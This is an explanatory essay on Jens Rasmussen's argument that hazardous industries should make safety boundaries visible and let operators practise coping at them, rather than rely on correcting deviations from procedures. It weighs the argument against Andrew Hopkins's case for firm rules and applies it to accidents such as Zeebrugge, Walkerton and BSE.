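# Rasmussen's case for visible safety boundaries and practised coping skills over enforcing a planned path

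## Rasmussen's proposal and the ideas behind it

Jens Rasmussen (1926–2018) was a Danish engineer who studied how people control hazardous systems such as reactors, chemical plants, ships and aircraft. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argued that those responsible for such systems put too much effort into correcting departures from a prescribed way of working. He thought they should instead find the boundary of safe operation, make it visible to the people doing the work, and give them the chance to learn how to cope at that boundary.

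Driving in winter shows the difference. One driver gets turn-by-turn orders, with a speed for each stretch, and an instructor who corrects every departure from them. The orders work as long as the road is as their writer expected, but not when a lorry blocks the lane or ice lies where nobody predicted it. A second driver has only a destination, but can see the edge of the road and has spent an afternoon on a skid pan, learning to feel when the tyres begin to slide and how to regain grip. This driver can steer around such hazards. Rasmussen wanted operators (the people who run or supervise a hazardous process, such as pilots, nurses or plant controllers) to be in the second driver's position.

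The turn-by-turn orders are a planned path, which is a sequence of actions that a procedure, rule or plan sets in advance. The boundary of safe operation, or "the boundary", is the set of conditions beyond which the operator may lose control and harm may follow. On an icy road, the boundary depends on speed, curve and grip, so the painted line marks it only roughly. The margin is the distance between current operation and the boundary. Close to the boundary is a recovery zone, where control is weakening but the operator can still regain it. For example, a car may have started to slide, but good steering will bring it back. Coping skills are the practised ability to notice the boundary approaching, stay inside it, and recover after starting to cross it.

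### From reactor instruments to legislation

Rasmussen earned his engineering degree in Copenhagen in 1950 and in 1956 joined Risø, the research establishment of Denmark's Atomic Energy Commission. He headed its Electronics Department, which supplied control equipment for other departments' experiments, from 1962 to 1987, according to a memorial tribute by Rouse, Sheridan and Pejtersen for the US National Academy of Engineering.

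Rasmussen's early work concerned hardware. In 1962 he and a colleague showed that safety systems with duplicated instruments could be extremely reliable if repairs met certain conditions. He shifted his focus after learning from accident records that incidents in nuclear power had more to do with human error than with failed safety equipment.

Engineers of the time treated reliability as a technical matter. Kant (2016), in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, describes how Rasmussen included the operator, for a reason that recurs throughout his later work. Designers cannot account for every combination of rare faults, and extra equipment for each would cost too much, so operators on site have to deal with the rest. Operators also cause problems, and Rasmussen and a co-author wrote in 1976 that the human element is "the imp of the system", since human inventiveness makes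 the effects of errors impossible to predict. Operators get used to their tasks and skip steps without noticing. According to Kant, Rasmussen wanted designs that would prevent the resulting malfunctions without penalising the people who had slipped.

Rasmussen's group went into control rooms and listened to operators think aloud as they made decisions. He recalls that the research then moved up to the people who prepare operators' working conditions, and later to managers and their mistakes. It finally reached experts in law, because society uses regulation to influence how much managers care about safety. Each discipline helped him design tools for individual decision makers, but none explained how a whole system of ministries, companies and control rooms succeeds or fails in keeping a hazard in check. So he went back to his starting point and treated safety as a control problem, with a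 physical process at the bottom and several layers of people above it who are all partly in charge.

### Three routes to safety

The proposal takes up about a page of the 1997 article. Rasmussen argued that working practice, under pressure to save money and effort, tends to drift towards the safety boundary until an ordinary variation in behaviour sets off an accident. If that is right, "fighting deviations" from a planned path is the wrong aim. Control should come from "making the boundaries explicit and known" and from opportunities to develop coping skills at the boundary. Rasmussen contrasted this with two more familiar ways of making skilled work safer.

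The obvious way to improve safety is to widen the margin, for example with better brakes or a stronger tank. Rasmussen expected people to use up much of the gain. Radar at sea is a standard example. *Why Do Complex Organizational Systems Fail?* (Rasmussen and Batstone, 1989), a summary of a World Bank workshop, reports that radar made transport in bad weather more efficient but no safer. Whether a wider margin helps then depends on what happens at the new boundary. Suppose a new tyre grips at higher speeds but loses its grip all at once, where the old one slid gradually. A driver who speeds up to use the extra grip has the same margin as before but less room to recover. The new tyre may therefore make the driver less safe, rather than just bringing a smaller benefit than expected.

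Companies also try to raise awareness of the boundary through instruction and motivation campaigns. These campaigns counter the pressure to save money and effort, which pushes work toward the boundary. Because that pressure is constant, the campaigns have to continue indefinitely to preserve the safety margin. Rasmussen granted that such efforts had helped bring industry to a high level of safety, but he doubted that they could achieve much more unless managers directed them at the specific conditions that shape behaviour in a particular kind of plant.

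Rasmussen thought the most promising approach was to identify the boundary explicitly, make it visible to the people whose actions matter, and let them learn to cope with it. This makes use of people's habit of adapting. They will look for easier and cheaper ways of working whatever anyone tells them, but if they can see the limit, they can stop short of it. Every day, a large margin also takes up time or money or reduces output, and a manager who cannot see what it protects against will trim it gradually under pressure, with nobody able to say how much remains. Rasmussen therefore suggested that working close to a known boundary may be both safer and more productive than demanding an excessive margin that decays unpredictably. Peter Benton, who chaired the World Bank workshop, compared this to a good sailor who, with a detailed chart of the reefs, can pass them with little margin and win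 the race.

Rasmussen rightly qualifies both halves of that claim with "may", because he reports no trial comparing the three routes. His support comes from accident investigations and control theory. The comparison holds only if the large margin really erodes and the operator's idea of where the boundary lies is accurate enough to work by. An operator who relies on a wrong idea of the boundary is worse off than one who keeps a large margin.

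### Following a plan and measuring the result

Rasmussen's preference comes from the distinction in control engineering between open-loop and closed-loop control. A timer that runs a boiler from six to eight every morning is open-loop. Somebody worked out beforehand how much heat the house would need, and the timer follows that plan whether the morning is mild or freezing. A thermostat is closed-loop. It measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the boiler on or off, so nobody has to predict the weather or whether someone will leave a window open.

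Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, illustrate the same point with weapons. A gunner firing ordinary artillery has to allow in advance for wind, rain and the movement of the target, and any change after the shot makes the shell miss. A target-seeking missile keeps measuring where the target is and adjusts its course. Its planners don't need to forecast the disturbances, but they do need to know that its range, speed and manoeuvrability are adequate to reach the target, because feedback can't keep the missile on course if it can't turn fast enough.

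The other requirement is a good sensor. Rasmussen wrote, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." For example, a thermostat next to a radiator controls the room's temperature poorly because it measures the warmer air near the radiator.

An inspector who observes and corrects every departure from procedure is closing a loop in a narrow sense, but the inspector measures distance from the plan, and the hazard may be somewhere else. Rasmussen classed management by plans, budgets and schedules as open-loop control. Managers remove deviations, revise the plan only when the planning period is over, and can cope with a disturbance only if the planners foresaw it. He acknowledged that this had worked in a stable market.

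Automation makes the measuring harder. Under supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed. The American engineer Thomas Sheridan divided this job into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, observed that these operators do little or nothing by hand and so cannot rely on "hands-on process feel". Someone therefore has to decide what a plant controller's display will show in place of physical cues like the sliding tyres a driver can feel.

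Designers in the 1980s were trying to plan for emergencies ever more completely, which left operators less and less to decide. Rasmussen and Goodstein thought this was the wrong direction. Real events vary more than any set of categories a designer can prepare, and the equipment available on the day depends on maintenance schedules and mistakes in earlier repairs. Advice prepared in advance therefore risked being trivial in frequent situations and wrong in rare ones. Rasmussen and Goodstein accepted automatic protection for emergencies too fast or too serious to leave to people. In other emergencies, they wanted to treat the operator as the designer's representative on site, with access to the designer's models of the plant and the reasons behind its design.

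### Defence in depth and the invisible margin

Much of the 1997 proposal had already appeared in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* (Rasmussen, 1989), a paper for a Tokyo conference in September 1989. The paper dealt with plants whose designers rely on defence in depth, which means using several independent protections, such as barriers, automatic shutdown and standby equipment, so that one failure alone does not cause an accident. If each of three protections is out of action one day in a hundred, and they fail independently, all three will be out together on one day in a million. Engineers cannot confirm such a low figure by waiting for accidents, so they calculate it from the failures of the separate parts, which are common enough to count.

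The weakness is that such a plant often shows no reaction to a single fault. Rasmussen remarked that people survive driving through Paris in the rush hour because their slips have immediately visible effects and they can correct them. A technician who leaves the valve of a standby pump closed gets no such signal, because production continues, and the fault remains. If two of the three protections are already out of action without anyone knowing, the chance of having no protection on a given day has risen from one in a million to one in a hundred.

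Rasmussen expected more benefit from reducing how long these hidden faults last than from making them rarer. This is plausible because replacing a yearly check with a daily one can cut a fault's duration by a factor of hundreds, and it is hard to imagine a training programme that makes people hundreds of times less likely to err.

Managers also cannot see safety margins shrinking, because the accounts record the savings from a leaner maintenance schedule but not the lost protection. Rasmussen noted that a separate safety programme is among the first things cut when money is short, because it has no visible results when it succeeds. He proposed making the current margin visible to decision makers at every level, with computer tools to alert them when they violated a precondition of safe operation and to display an index of the current level of safety. He also suggested that visible limits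 might serve a company better economically than "blind" operation on static and over-cautious safety factors.

Rasmussen and Batstone describe an existing tool of this kind, a program for personal computers that calculated how far a nuclear plant's safety index would fall if staff took a given piece of equipment out of service. The authority that commissioned the program wanted it for inspections and did not approve it for running the plant, reasoning that managers are not supposed to operate at a reduced level of safety. Managers therefore did not have the program's display when ordinary maintenance reduced safety.

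The 1989 paper also contains an ambiguity about the margin. The margin there is the distance to an accepted level of risk, a limit that analysts calculate and society approves. In 1997 Rasmussen also writes of the boundary at which people lose control of the process. A plant with two of its three protections disabled may exceed the accepted risk and still run for years without anyone losing control of it. A manager planning maintenance needs to know about the accepted risk, while an operator during a disturbance needs to know how close the process is to going out of control.

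The Tokyo paper hardly covers practice, but the account of the October 1988 World Bank workshop does. In it, Rasmussen and Batstone note that analysts usually assume a person in a nuclear plant makes an error once in every ten to a thousand opportunities, while teams in air traffic control and on the flight decks of aircraft carriers have about one ultimate failure in ten million. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a team fails only after its members have had the chance to catch an individual's slip. Rasmussen and Batstone were interested in this ability to catch mistakes. The teams work in constant contact with the hazard, under conditions where they can still reverse a mistake, and Rasmussen and Batstone thought such contact "probably essential" for knowing where the boundary lies and learning to recover. They left open how to give operators the same opportunity in a plant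 designed to keep them well away from danger.

The strategy again left out practice when Rasmussen and Svedung restated it in 2000. They still called for identifying the boundary and making it visible, but they now proposed counteracting the pressures that drive decision makers towards it instead of learning to cope. This suits managers and regulators, who have some power over budgets and deadlines, but is less useful to a pilot or a plant controller, who may have to act when the safety margin is already gone.

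In the 1997 version, Rasmussen proposed finding the safety boundary, showing it to the person in control, and letting that person practise coping there. In control engineering terms, these steps supply the limit, the measurement and the ability to respond.

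## Why correcting deviations from a plan falls short, and where it works

Rasmussen's objection to enforcing a planned path starts with the observation that, in ordinary work, a task's objectives leave people many choices about how and when to do it. A nurse giving twelve patients their morning medicines can begin at either end of the ward, collect the drugs all together or one patient at a time, and leave a sleeping patient until last. Anyone who writes the job down as a sequence of acts has to settle these choices in advance.

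Someone writing an instruction settles the choices a task leaves open by adding criteria that seem rational in advance, such as the shortest walk, but cannot foresee conditions on the ward on a given morning. Instruction writers also tend to treat each task in isolation, while people at work usually have several under way. Suppose one hospital rule forbids interruptions to the medicine round and another requires staff to answer call bells within a minute. Both rules are sensible, and a nurse can obey both on a quiet morning. But if a bell rings during the round and no colleague is free, the nurse has to break one of them.

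Rasmussen concluded that in practice rules and instructions are "never followed to the letter". He pointed to the work-to-rule, a form of strike in which civil servants slow down an office by doing exactly what their instructions require. The tactic would be pointless if the instructions described how the office normally works. The slowdown doesn't prove that the steps people usually skip are useless, though, because some may matter in only one case in a thousand.

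Experience widens the gap between instructions and practice. In his field studies, Rasmussen found that people in a familiar job know the normal flow of activity by heart. They choose between familiar options using only the information they need to tell them apart, rather than analysing each situation afresh. A procedure that calls for a full assessment at every step therefore describes something experienced operators no longer do.

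### Human error and the choice of standard

If people routinely depart from written procedures, an investigator who looks for a broken rule after an accident will easily find one. Rasmussen noted that the person who broke it may have been following established practice, but is still likely to be punished. He thought it "no wonder" that accident reviews often report human error as a determining factor in 70–80% of cases.

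Finding that a crew broke a rule before an accident may reveal little about the cause. Suppose crews at a plant skip a certain check on 90 shifts out of 100, and the check has no effect on safety. About 90% of accidents will then happen on shifts when the crew skipped it, and someone who reads only the accident reports may well blame the skipping. To find out whether the check matters, an investigator also has to know how often crews skip it when nothing goes wrong. The same caution applies to a UK Civil Aviation Authority study, which found that deliberate non-adherence to procedures was one of the most frequent causal or circumstantial factors in accidents, as were incorrect or inadequate procedures.

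Calling an act an error also requires a standard to judge it by. Rigby, who studied human reliability in the manufacture of nuclear weapons, defined an error in 1970 as an action that exceeds "some limit of acceptability". Rasmussen took this to mean that whether an act counts as an error depends on the judge's perspective and chosen reference point.

Investigators also choose where to stop looking for causes. Rasmussen's article maps an accident in which an oil truck ended up in a roadside ditch in snowy weather, its tank ruptured, and the oil reached a drinking-water supply. An investigator who wants to assign blame can stop at the driver's speed, but one who wants to prevent another spill has reason to go on to the choice of route, the design of the tank and the road maintenance budget, all of which appear on the map.

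Some errors are errors whatever standard the investigator prefers. A truck that takes an icy bend too fast will leave the road, because the grip of the tyres limits how fast it can turn. Rasmussen's criticism is strongest where the standard is a written procedure and nobody has checked whether departing from it makes harm more likely.

Officials often skip that check when they respond to accidents. After a fireworks explosion in the Netherlands, for example, investigators named illegal storage containers and trade in illegal fireworks as the main causes. Mascini (2005) writes that such findings almost automatically lead to more inspections and heavier sanctions. Mascini studied why workers at a coke factory broke health and safety rules, and questioned the assumption that the rules are good and those who break them are in the wrong.

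In the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the operators broke rules that protected against a real danger. The British psychologist James Reason counted seven human actions that led directly to the accident, five of them departures from written procedures. The operators were testing a way to power the emergency cooling pumps during the two to three minutes before standby diesel generators could take over. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-based Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason writes that people usually break safety rules deliberately but without malice, and that the Chernobyl operators faced a "double bind". Their situation may explain why they broke the rules, but breaking them was still dangerous.

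### How people use procedures at work

Rasmussen wrote that researchers had repeatedly found operators modifying instructions even in nuclear control rooms, where procedures are unusually detailed and operators unusually well trained. He cited work that Fujita presented in Tokyo in 1991 and Kim Vicente and colleagues' 1995 field study of how operators monitor the Pickering nuclear station in Canada. He judged the violations "quite rational", given the operators' workload and the time they had.

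Emergencies leave less room for improvisation, and crews follow highly prescriptive written procedures. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) watched crews handle demanding simulated emergencies for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to learn what part the crews' understanding of the situation still played. In a number of cases, crews needed that understanding to deal with aspects of the event that the procedures did not fully cover, so people following a procedure still have to notice when it no longer fits the situation.

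However, operators don't necessarily perform well when procedures don't cover the situation. In *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, Andersen and colleagues (2018) analysed a simulation in which five crews of licensed operators faced situations that their procedures could not resolve. The crews' decisions showed bias. Five crews are too few to say how common this is, but the result is evidence against assuming that experienced people will reason soundly simply because they no longer have to follow procedures. Rasmussen's proposal depends on giving them better information, in the form of visible safety boundaries, and practice in using it.

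*Understanding Procedure Development in Nuclear Domain with Practice Theory*, a study of how staff at a Finnish nuclear plant write procedures, treats written procedures and operators' competence as complementary. It describes procedures as resources for action that people need skill to apply.

Outside nuclear power, the reasons for breaking rules are more mixed than Rasmussen's account suggests. Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, in *Bending The Rules*, identify four:

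- People expect that they will have to bend the rules to get the work done.
- They feel able and experienced enough to do the job without following procedures slavishly.
- They see opportunities for short cuts, or for doing the job better.
- Poor planning and preparation leave them to solve problems as they arise.

Rasmussen's argument fits cases where workers expect to have to bend the rules or where the work is poorly planned, since in both the written path doesn't match the job. It fits less well when workers are simply confident or see a short cut. They may then be leaving a usable path, and a manager who treats every departure as a sensible adaptation will miss this.

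Road maintenance, which is also heavily regulated, shows where workers' own judgement is needed and where it is weak. *Catching them at it* (Iszatt-White, 2007), an ethnographic study of road workers, distinguishes two kinds of risk. Some hazards remain even when a crew follows best practice completely, so the crew has to be heedful as well as compliant. Workers underestimate other hazards because the harm is delayed or uncertain. Hearing loss is an example of delayed harm, since a worker who goes without ear protection may notice nothing for years. People can't develop coping skills without some sign that they have gone too far, so for risks like this a firm rule has an advantage over experience.

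### Directions and maps

In *Cognitive Work Analysis* (1999), Vicente compared prescribing actions to giving directions, which list the turns to take. He compared describing the workplace to providing a map, which shows the streets so the traveller can choose a route.

Suppose a visitor has to walk from a station to a hotel two blocks east and two blocks north, in a town with a grid of streets. Directions to go two blocks east and then two blocks north take almost no thought to follow, but if builders have closed the first block to the east, the visitor can't start and has no alternative. A map shows six equally short routes, three of which avoid the closed block, but the visitor has to find the station on it, compare the routes, choose one and keep track of the turns.

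An analyst who studies a task step by step produces something like directions, while one who studies the equipment and its limits produces something like a map that stays valid whichever job the operator is doing. A plant controller's map might show which pumps can feed a tank, which valves connect them and how much pressure each pipe can take. If the usual pump fails, the controller can use it to look for another way to supply the tank.

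A map takes more thought to use than directions, and an operator may need it in an emergency, when there is little time. A newcomer may not know enough to choose between routes, and even an expert will be slower on an ordinary day if they plan every trip from scratch. A traveller who carries both can follow the directions until they fail and then use the map. In a plant, this would mean keeping the standard procedure and also giving operators the information they need to depart from it safely.

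### The case for firm rules

Regulators had been moving away from detailed prescriptions before Rasmussen's article. In Britain, the Robens Committee complained in 1972 that the system encouraged too much reliance on state regulation and too little personal responsibility. In the United States, the "general duty clause" requires employers to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, but lets them decide how. Rasmussen supported this trend because American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules, and technology changed faster than that. He thought people who knew the local conditions should write the details. He also reported public concern that less prescriptive laws were too loose and hard to enforce.

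The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins raised a related concern in *Risk-management and rule-compliance* (2011). He accepted that companies should manage risk, and saw this as complementary to following rules, but argued that risk management offers very little guidance to "end point decision-makers", the people at the bottom of the hierarchy who have to decide what to do on the spot. A company may aim to keep the risk of an explosion acceptably low, but a controller watching the pressure rise needs to know when to shut the plant down. Hopkins therefore wanted companies to turn risk management into rules for these people wherever possible, and showed that this already happens for a wide range of operating decisions.

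Firm rules also help when a small risk is taken many times. Suppose a short cut carries a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each time. On any one day, a sensible person could decide that the time saved is worth the risk. But someone who takes the short cut daily for ten years does so about 3,650 times, and the chance of at least one accident is then about 30%. Judging case by case can seem reasonable every time and still add up to a bad policy. Someone writing a rule can take the total risk into account.

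Hopkins used the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery as one of his main examples. BP had a general rule about how far temporary buildings should stand from hazardous equipment, based on a distance at which its engineers considered the risk of death extremely low. The company allowed a site-specific risk analysis to override the rule, and local judgement replaced a sound limit with a worse one. The team that carried out the analysis didn't understand how to do the calculations it required. Staff placed trailers much closer to a vent, at one point only 120 feet away, and workers in and around the trailers died in the explosion.

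People usually have time to think when they make planning decisions, such as where to place trailers. Hopkins argued that decisions about design and investment need firm rules as much as operating decisions do, though he acknowledged that this was more controversial. According to *Rules – Who Needs Them?*, an article in the Australian trade publication AMSJ, he had argued in an earlier working paper that the emphasis had shifted too far towards risk management, while recognising the need for balance. The article adds that rules have to be quite specific, because broad ones, such as always wearing a seatbelt, are more likely to seem inappropriate in some circumstances, and people then start to treat them as optional.

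### Where Rasmussen accepted a fixed sequence

Rasmussen still considered step-by-step task analysis useful where the technical system controls behaviour very tightly. His example was the production of nuclear weapons, which was closely controlled and planned in advance. The plan described nearly the whole job, so managers could use departures from it as an effective measure for planning and controlling the work.

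He also accepted this approach for maintaining a plant's protective equipment. This is routine work in which staff can reach a stable level of training, so an analyst can identify a normal sequence of steps and estimate how often someone will fail to complete it. Such estimates had been very important for predicting how reliable safety systems would be.

Another reason to use a fixed sequence for maintenance is that normal production doesn't reveal some mistakes, such as a technician leaving a standby pump's valve closed. Comparing the work with a checklist may be the only practical way to catch such a mistake.

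These exceptions cover a good deal of safety work. The case for correcting departures from a planned path gets stronger as tasks become more stable and repetitive, and as operators get less feedback on their actions in time to adjust them.

### Is a pressure limit a path or a boundary?

Many safety rules don't prescribe a path. The rule "stop heating at 10 bar" marks a boundary and specifies what to do there. Operators may heat the tank slowly or quickly and open the valves in different orders, as long as they stop heating at the limit. The rule "open valve A, wait four minutes, then open valve B" does prescribe a path, because an operator who reaches the same result another way has broken it.

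Rasmussen and Hopkins disagree less than they seem to. Rasmussen objected to judging people by a prescribed sequence of acts and wanted explicit boundaries. A pressure limit and a minimum distance for trailers are explicit boundaries, and they are also the kind of firm rule that Hopkins defended. A manager could adopt both positions by setting clear limits and letting experienced staff choose how to work within them.

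Some rules about sequence also pass the test, at least partly. Before loosening a bolt on a pipe, a fitter has to close the valves, lock them and check for pressure. The order matters because the fitter can't see whether the pipe is still under pressure. But the rule covers only a few steps and lets the fitter choose how to do the rest of the repair, so it works like a boundary that marks when the pipe is safe to open.

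The remaining disagreement is about where to put the limit and who may move it. Suppose a rule tells the operator to stop heating at 10 bar, control of the process is lost at 12 bar, and pressure keeps rising for five minutes after heating stops. At the usual rate of 0.2 bar a minute, the pressure peaks at 11 bar. If a new raw material doubles the rate, the pressure reaches 12 bar even though the operator obeyed the rule. A fixed limit therefore depends on a guess about local conditions, as a procedure does, but the guess is smaller and easier to check, particularly if a display shows the rule's limit beside the physical one.

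A more cautious limit, such as 8 bar, would cover the new material but reduce output on every ordinary day. Rasmussen hoped to replace static safety factors like this with better knowledge of the actual margin. Hopkins's argument favours a fixed limit, because an operator who is allowed to recalculate the limit may also persuade themselves to exceed it. Much depends on whether the operator can measure the margin reliably in the time available; if they cannot, the fixed limit is safer.

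Shift managers at one two-reactor nuclear station used both kinds of control. When a fault developed, they first made sure they were complying with the station's operating instructions. They then drew a "line in the sand", a point beyond which they would not let the situation go. They could thus use their judgement to add a limit for that fault without loosening the official ones.

Somebody also has to revise the official limits when conditions change. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two opposing models. In the top-down model, experts write fixed and comprehensive rules, and managers impose them and treat violations as bad behaviour to suppress. In the bottom-up model, rules are local and changing, operators are experts who help to create them, and competence is largely the ability to adapt rules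 to real situations as they vary. The top-down model suits novices and the few rules that nobody should ever break, but it can leave a rule in force long after the work has changed. The bottom-up model makes better use of experience, but a group may adapt its rules until they no longer include a protection whose purpose it has forgotten.

In a companion paper, Hale and Borys combined the two in a framework for managing rules, centred on monitoring and adapting them. They wanted the people who follow the rules to help write and update them. Operators would regularly discuss problems with their supervisors, and through them with technical, safety and legal experts. In the pressure example, an operator who noticed the faster rise would report it, and an engineer would recalculate the limit before the next batch. When someone departed from a rule, both the operator's action and the rule would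 be checked. Hale and Borys proposed the framework for field testing, so it is a reasoned suggestion and has not been shown to be an improvement.

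## How work moves towards the boundary

Rasmussen's case for visible boundaries rests partly on his prediction that working practice drifts towards the boundary even when nobody is careless. He called this movement migration and explained it with a diagram in his 1997 article.

### The three edges of the diagram

Three boundaries enclose an area that represents all the workable ways of doing a job. Work that crosses the boundary to economic failure costs more than it earns. If it crosses the boundary to unacceptable workload, people cannot or will not keep up. If it crosses the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, it no longer does what it should, and people may lose control of a hazardous process. For a ferry in port, crossing these boundaries might mean a turnaround so slow that the route loses money, a pace that exhausts the crew, or a departure before the ship is fit for sea.

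Two gradients act inside the area, each a steady pressure that makes some directions of change more attractive than others. Managers supply a cost gradient that pushes work away from economic failure. The crew discover for themselves an effort gradient that pushes work away from exhaustion. Moving away from both edges brings the work closer to the third, the safety boundary.

Work varies from day to day. A lorry arrives late or a colleague is off sick, so people do the job a little differently. Rasmussen compared these small changes to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Suppose a crew one person short lets a single sailor do two jobs, and the ship leaves on time. The crew has learned that this can work, and may do it again when everyone is present. As conditions vary, people keep trying new ways of working, and under steady pressure to save money and effort, the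 cheaper and easier ones are the most likely to last. Besides cost and effort, Rasmussen listed the risk of failure and the joy of exploration among the things that guide people's choices.

The diagram shows safety campaigns as a counter gradient, an arrow pointing back towards the middle. They help to produce a perceived boundary, where workers believe the boundary lies. Rasmussen drew it some way inside the real boundary and labelled the strip between them the error margin.

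*Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, points out that Rasmussen meant the drawing to show people moving around in a space of possible ways to work, though it looks like a system's state moving through a space of possible states. The difference matters in a large organisation, where a planner and a sailor can each seem, from their own position, to be well inside a safe area while the ship is in danger.

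The diagram has no scales, so it can't show how far practice will move in a month. It also fits almost any outcome, because drift counts as support and someone who finds no drift can credit the safety campaign. To test the idea, a researcher would have to measure the pressures separately from the practice and follow both over time. The explanation has nonetheless lasted. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, published in 2025, attributes the drift to a continuing pursuit of efficiency, in which people limit their own effort and organisations limit their costs.

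### Zeebrugge and the boundary nobody could see

In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized. Rasmussen used the accident to show how people in separate departments can create the conditions for a disaster while each does their normal work.

Rasmussen's causal tree has two main branches. One concerns the ship's stability, which suffered because a shipyard had added equipment, lorry companies routinely exceeded their declared loads, and the passenger department allowed too many passengers on board. The other concerns how the crew left port. Operations managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and they put the crew under time pressure. The docking procedure changed, and the crew's working patterns and rules of thumb became unsafe.

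An example with invented numbers shows why nobody noticed. Suppose a ferry has ten units of stability in reserve and needs four to survive a mistake with the doors. New equipment uses up two units, overloaded lorries three and extra passengers two. Any two of these changes leave at least five units, but all three leave only three, and a mistake with the doors will then sink the ship. The passenger manager who allows the extra passengers may have safely made the same decision last year, but other people's changes have since moved the boundary of what is safe.

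Defence in depth makes this movement towards the boundary harder to notice, because breaking one protection has no visible effect. Rasmussen expected such protections to deteriorate systematically over time wherever the pressure to save money dominates.

He also argued that preventing the final mistake would have achieved little, because something else would very likely have caused the accident at another time. This is plausible when protections have decayed so far that many ordinary variations could set off a disaster, but it goes too far as a general rule. An interlock that stops a ferry from leaving with its doors open prevents accidents from that cause whatever the passenger department does, as long as somebody maintains it.

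Similar pressures affected organisations above the shipping company. Rasmussen used supertanker and car-ferry accidents to describe how shipping had changed in the depressed market of the 1980s. Competition had neutralised the insurers and national administrations that might have restrained shipowners, and the owners influenced the classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and survey them. These societies communicated poorly with both legislators and designers. Captains received inadequate guidance, and technology was changing too fast for them to compensate by learning on the job. This rapid change is also a problem for Rasmussen's own proposal, because experience near a boundary can go out of date.

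### Evidence from outbreaks and an anaesthesia department

Rasmussen cited court reports on Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and the chemical accidents at Bhopal and Flixborough as evidence of systematic migration. Other researchers have since applied his framework to disasters he didn't use to build it.

In May 2000, *E. coli* bacteria contaminated the water supply of Walkerton, a Canadian town of about 4,800 people. Seven people died and 2,300 fell ill. Vicente and Christoffersen (2006) compared the findings of the 700-page public inquiry report with the predictions of Rasmussen's framework and found that they closely matched. The causes ranged from physical conditions and unsafe working practices to weak oversight and budget cuts by the provincial government. Some of the pressures had been present for 20 years, and the people involved had largely lacked feedback about their effect on safety. The lack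 of feedback is the more useful finding, because budget cuts are common and most don't lead to contaminated water.

Cassano-Piché and colleagues applied the same approach to bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in Britain. They used an AcciMap, Rasmussen's chart for arranging the causes of an accident by level, from government down to equipment. Nayak and Waterson recount in *'When Food Kills'* that BSE entered the human and animal food supply between 1986 and 1996 despite regulators' efforts. By 2006 the epidemic had killed about 150 people in the UK. Lost exports and lower domestic demand for beef came to £1.15 billion.

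BSE fits the migration model less well than Walkerton does, because for years nobody knew where the boundary was. Cattle caught the disease from contaminated meat and bone meal in their feed. According to the risk-governance organisation IRGC (2018), officials had no diagnostic test at the time and had to reason by analogy with scrapie, a similar disease in sheep that was not known to pass to other species. Pressure can explain why people move towards a boundary, but it doesn't explain why they fail to recognise one that scientists haven't yet found. Even a feed producer under no financial pressure could have crossed this one in good faith.

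Nayak and Waterson made AcciMaps of two British outbreaks of *E. coli* O157. The 1996 outbreak in Scotland infected 496 people and killed 18, while the 2005 outbreak in Wales infected 157 and killed one. One researcher drew the charts from the official reports, the other reviewed them, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They found some contributing factors in both outbreaks and others in only one. In the Scottish case, a butcher's business looked like a small shop but employed 40 people and supplied other outlets, and it had no documented system for keeping track of those outlets.

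All these studies start from a disaster and work backwards. An analyst who searches a long inquiry report for financial pressure and poor communication will probably find both, just as an investigator looking for a broken rule will find one. The studies show that the framework can organise an account of what happened, but to show that migration raises the chance of disaster, researchers would also have to examine towns that had similar budget cuts and kept their water clean.

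*The natural lifespan of a safety policy* (Maurice, Auroy and Vincent, 2010) avoids part of this problem because it followed a rule in an anaesthesia department from its introduction. The rule required anaesthetists to record in the patient's file, on the day before surgery, which drugs they would use to start and maintain the anaesthesia and to control the airway. The researchers used 717 patient records to measure compliance before the rule came in, immediately afterwards, and again after six and twelve months. The medical staff did not know the study's protocol. Compliance at first rose as high as 86% for some items, and then declined.

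A major trigger for the erosion was a senior doctor who didn't comply. Rasmussen's diagram has no arrow for the influence of a colleague's example. The senior doctor may have skipped the form to save effort, but the others also had an example to follow, and when a respected person breaks a rule, colleagues can take it to be unimportant. A manager who wanted to slow this kind of drift might do better to start with the senior staff than with a general campaign.

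The study comes closest of these to observing migration directly, but it covers a single department and measures how far practice was from a rule, which may differ from how close it was to causing harm. The records would look the same whether recording the drugs a day early made little difference to patients or protected them by giving a colleague time to notice an allergy.

### Risk homeostasis and the feel of control

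Risk homeostasis, a theory proposed by the psychologist Gerald Wilde, is another possible explanation for why people migrate back towards a boundary after a safety improvement. The theory is that people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they perceive stable. On this view, a driver whose car becomes safer will drive faster or pay less attention until the journey feels as risky as before.

Rasmussen accepted that such compensation happens. He cited work by Aschenbrenner and colleagues (1986) on anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard, and a later study of separate bicycle paths. But he disagreed that people hold risk steady. He thought drivers stay close to the point where they would lose control, guided by how the car responds rather than by an abstract quantity such as risk. He suspected that the idea of risk homeostasis came from basing a theory of behaviour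 too narrowly on accidents and errors. Taylor, another traffic researcher he discussed, thought drivers try to keep their arousal constant, so they speed up when a road becomes undemanding.

A rise in speed after a car gets better brakes would fit all three explanations. A better test would separate what drivers know from what they can feel. Suppose a garage fits brakes that stop a car sooner in an emergency but feel the same in ordinary driving, and tells only half the owners about the improvement. If perceived risk governs behaviour, the informed owners should take more chances than the others. If the feel of the car governs it, the two groups should drive alike until somebody has to brake hard. Wilde could reply that perceived risk comes mostly from the feel of the car, and then the theories would be hard to tell apart.

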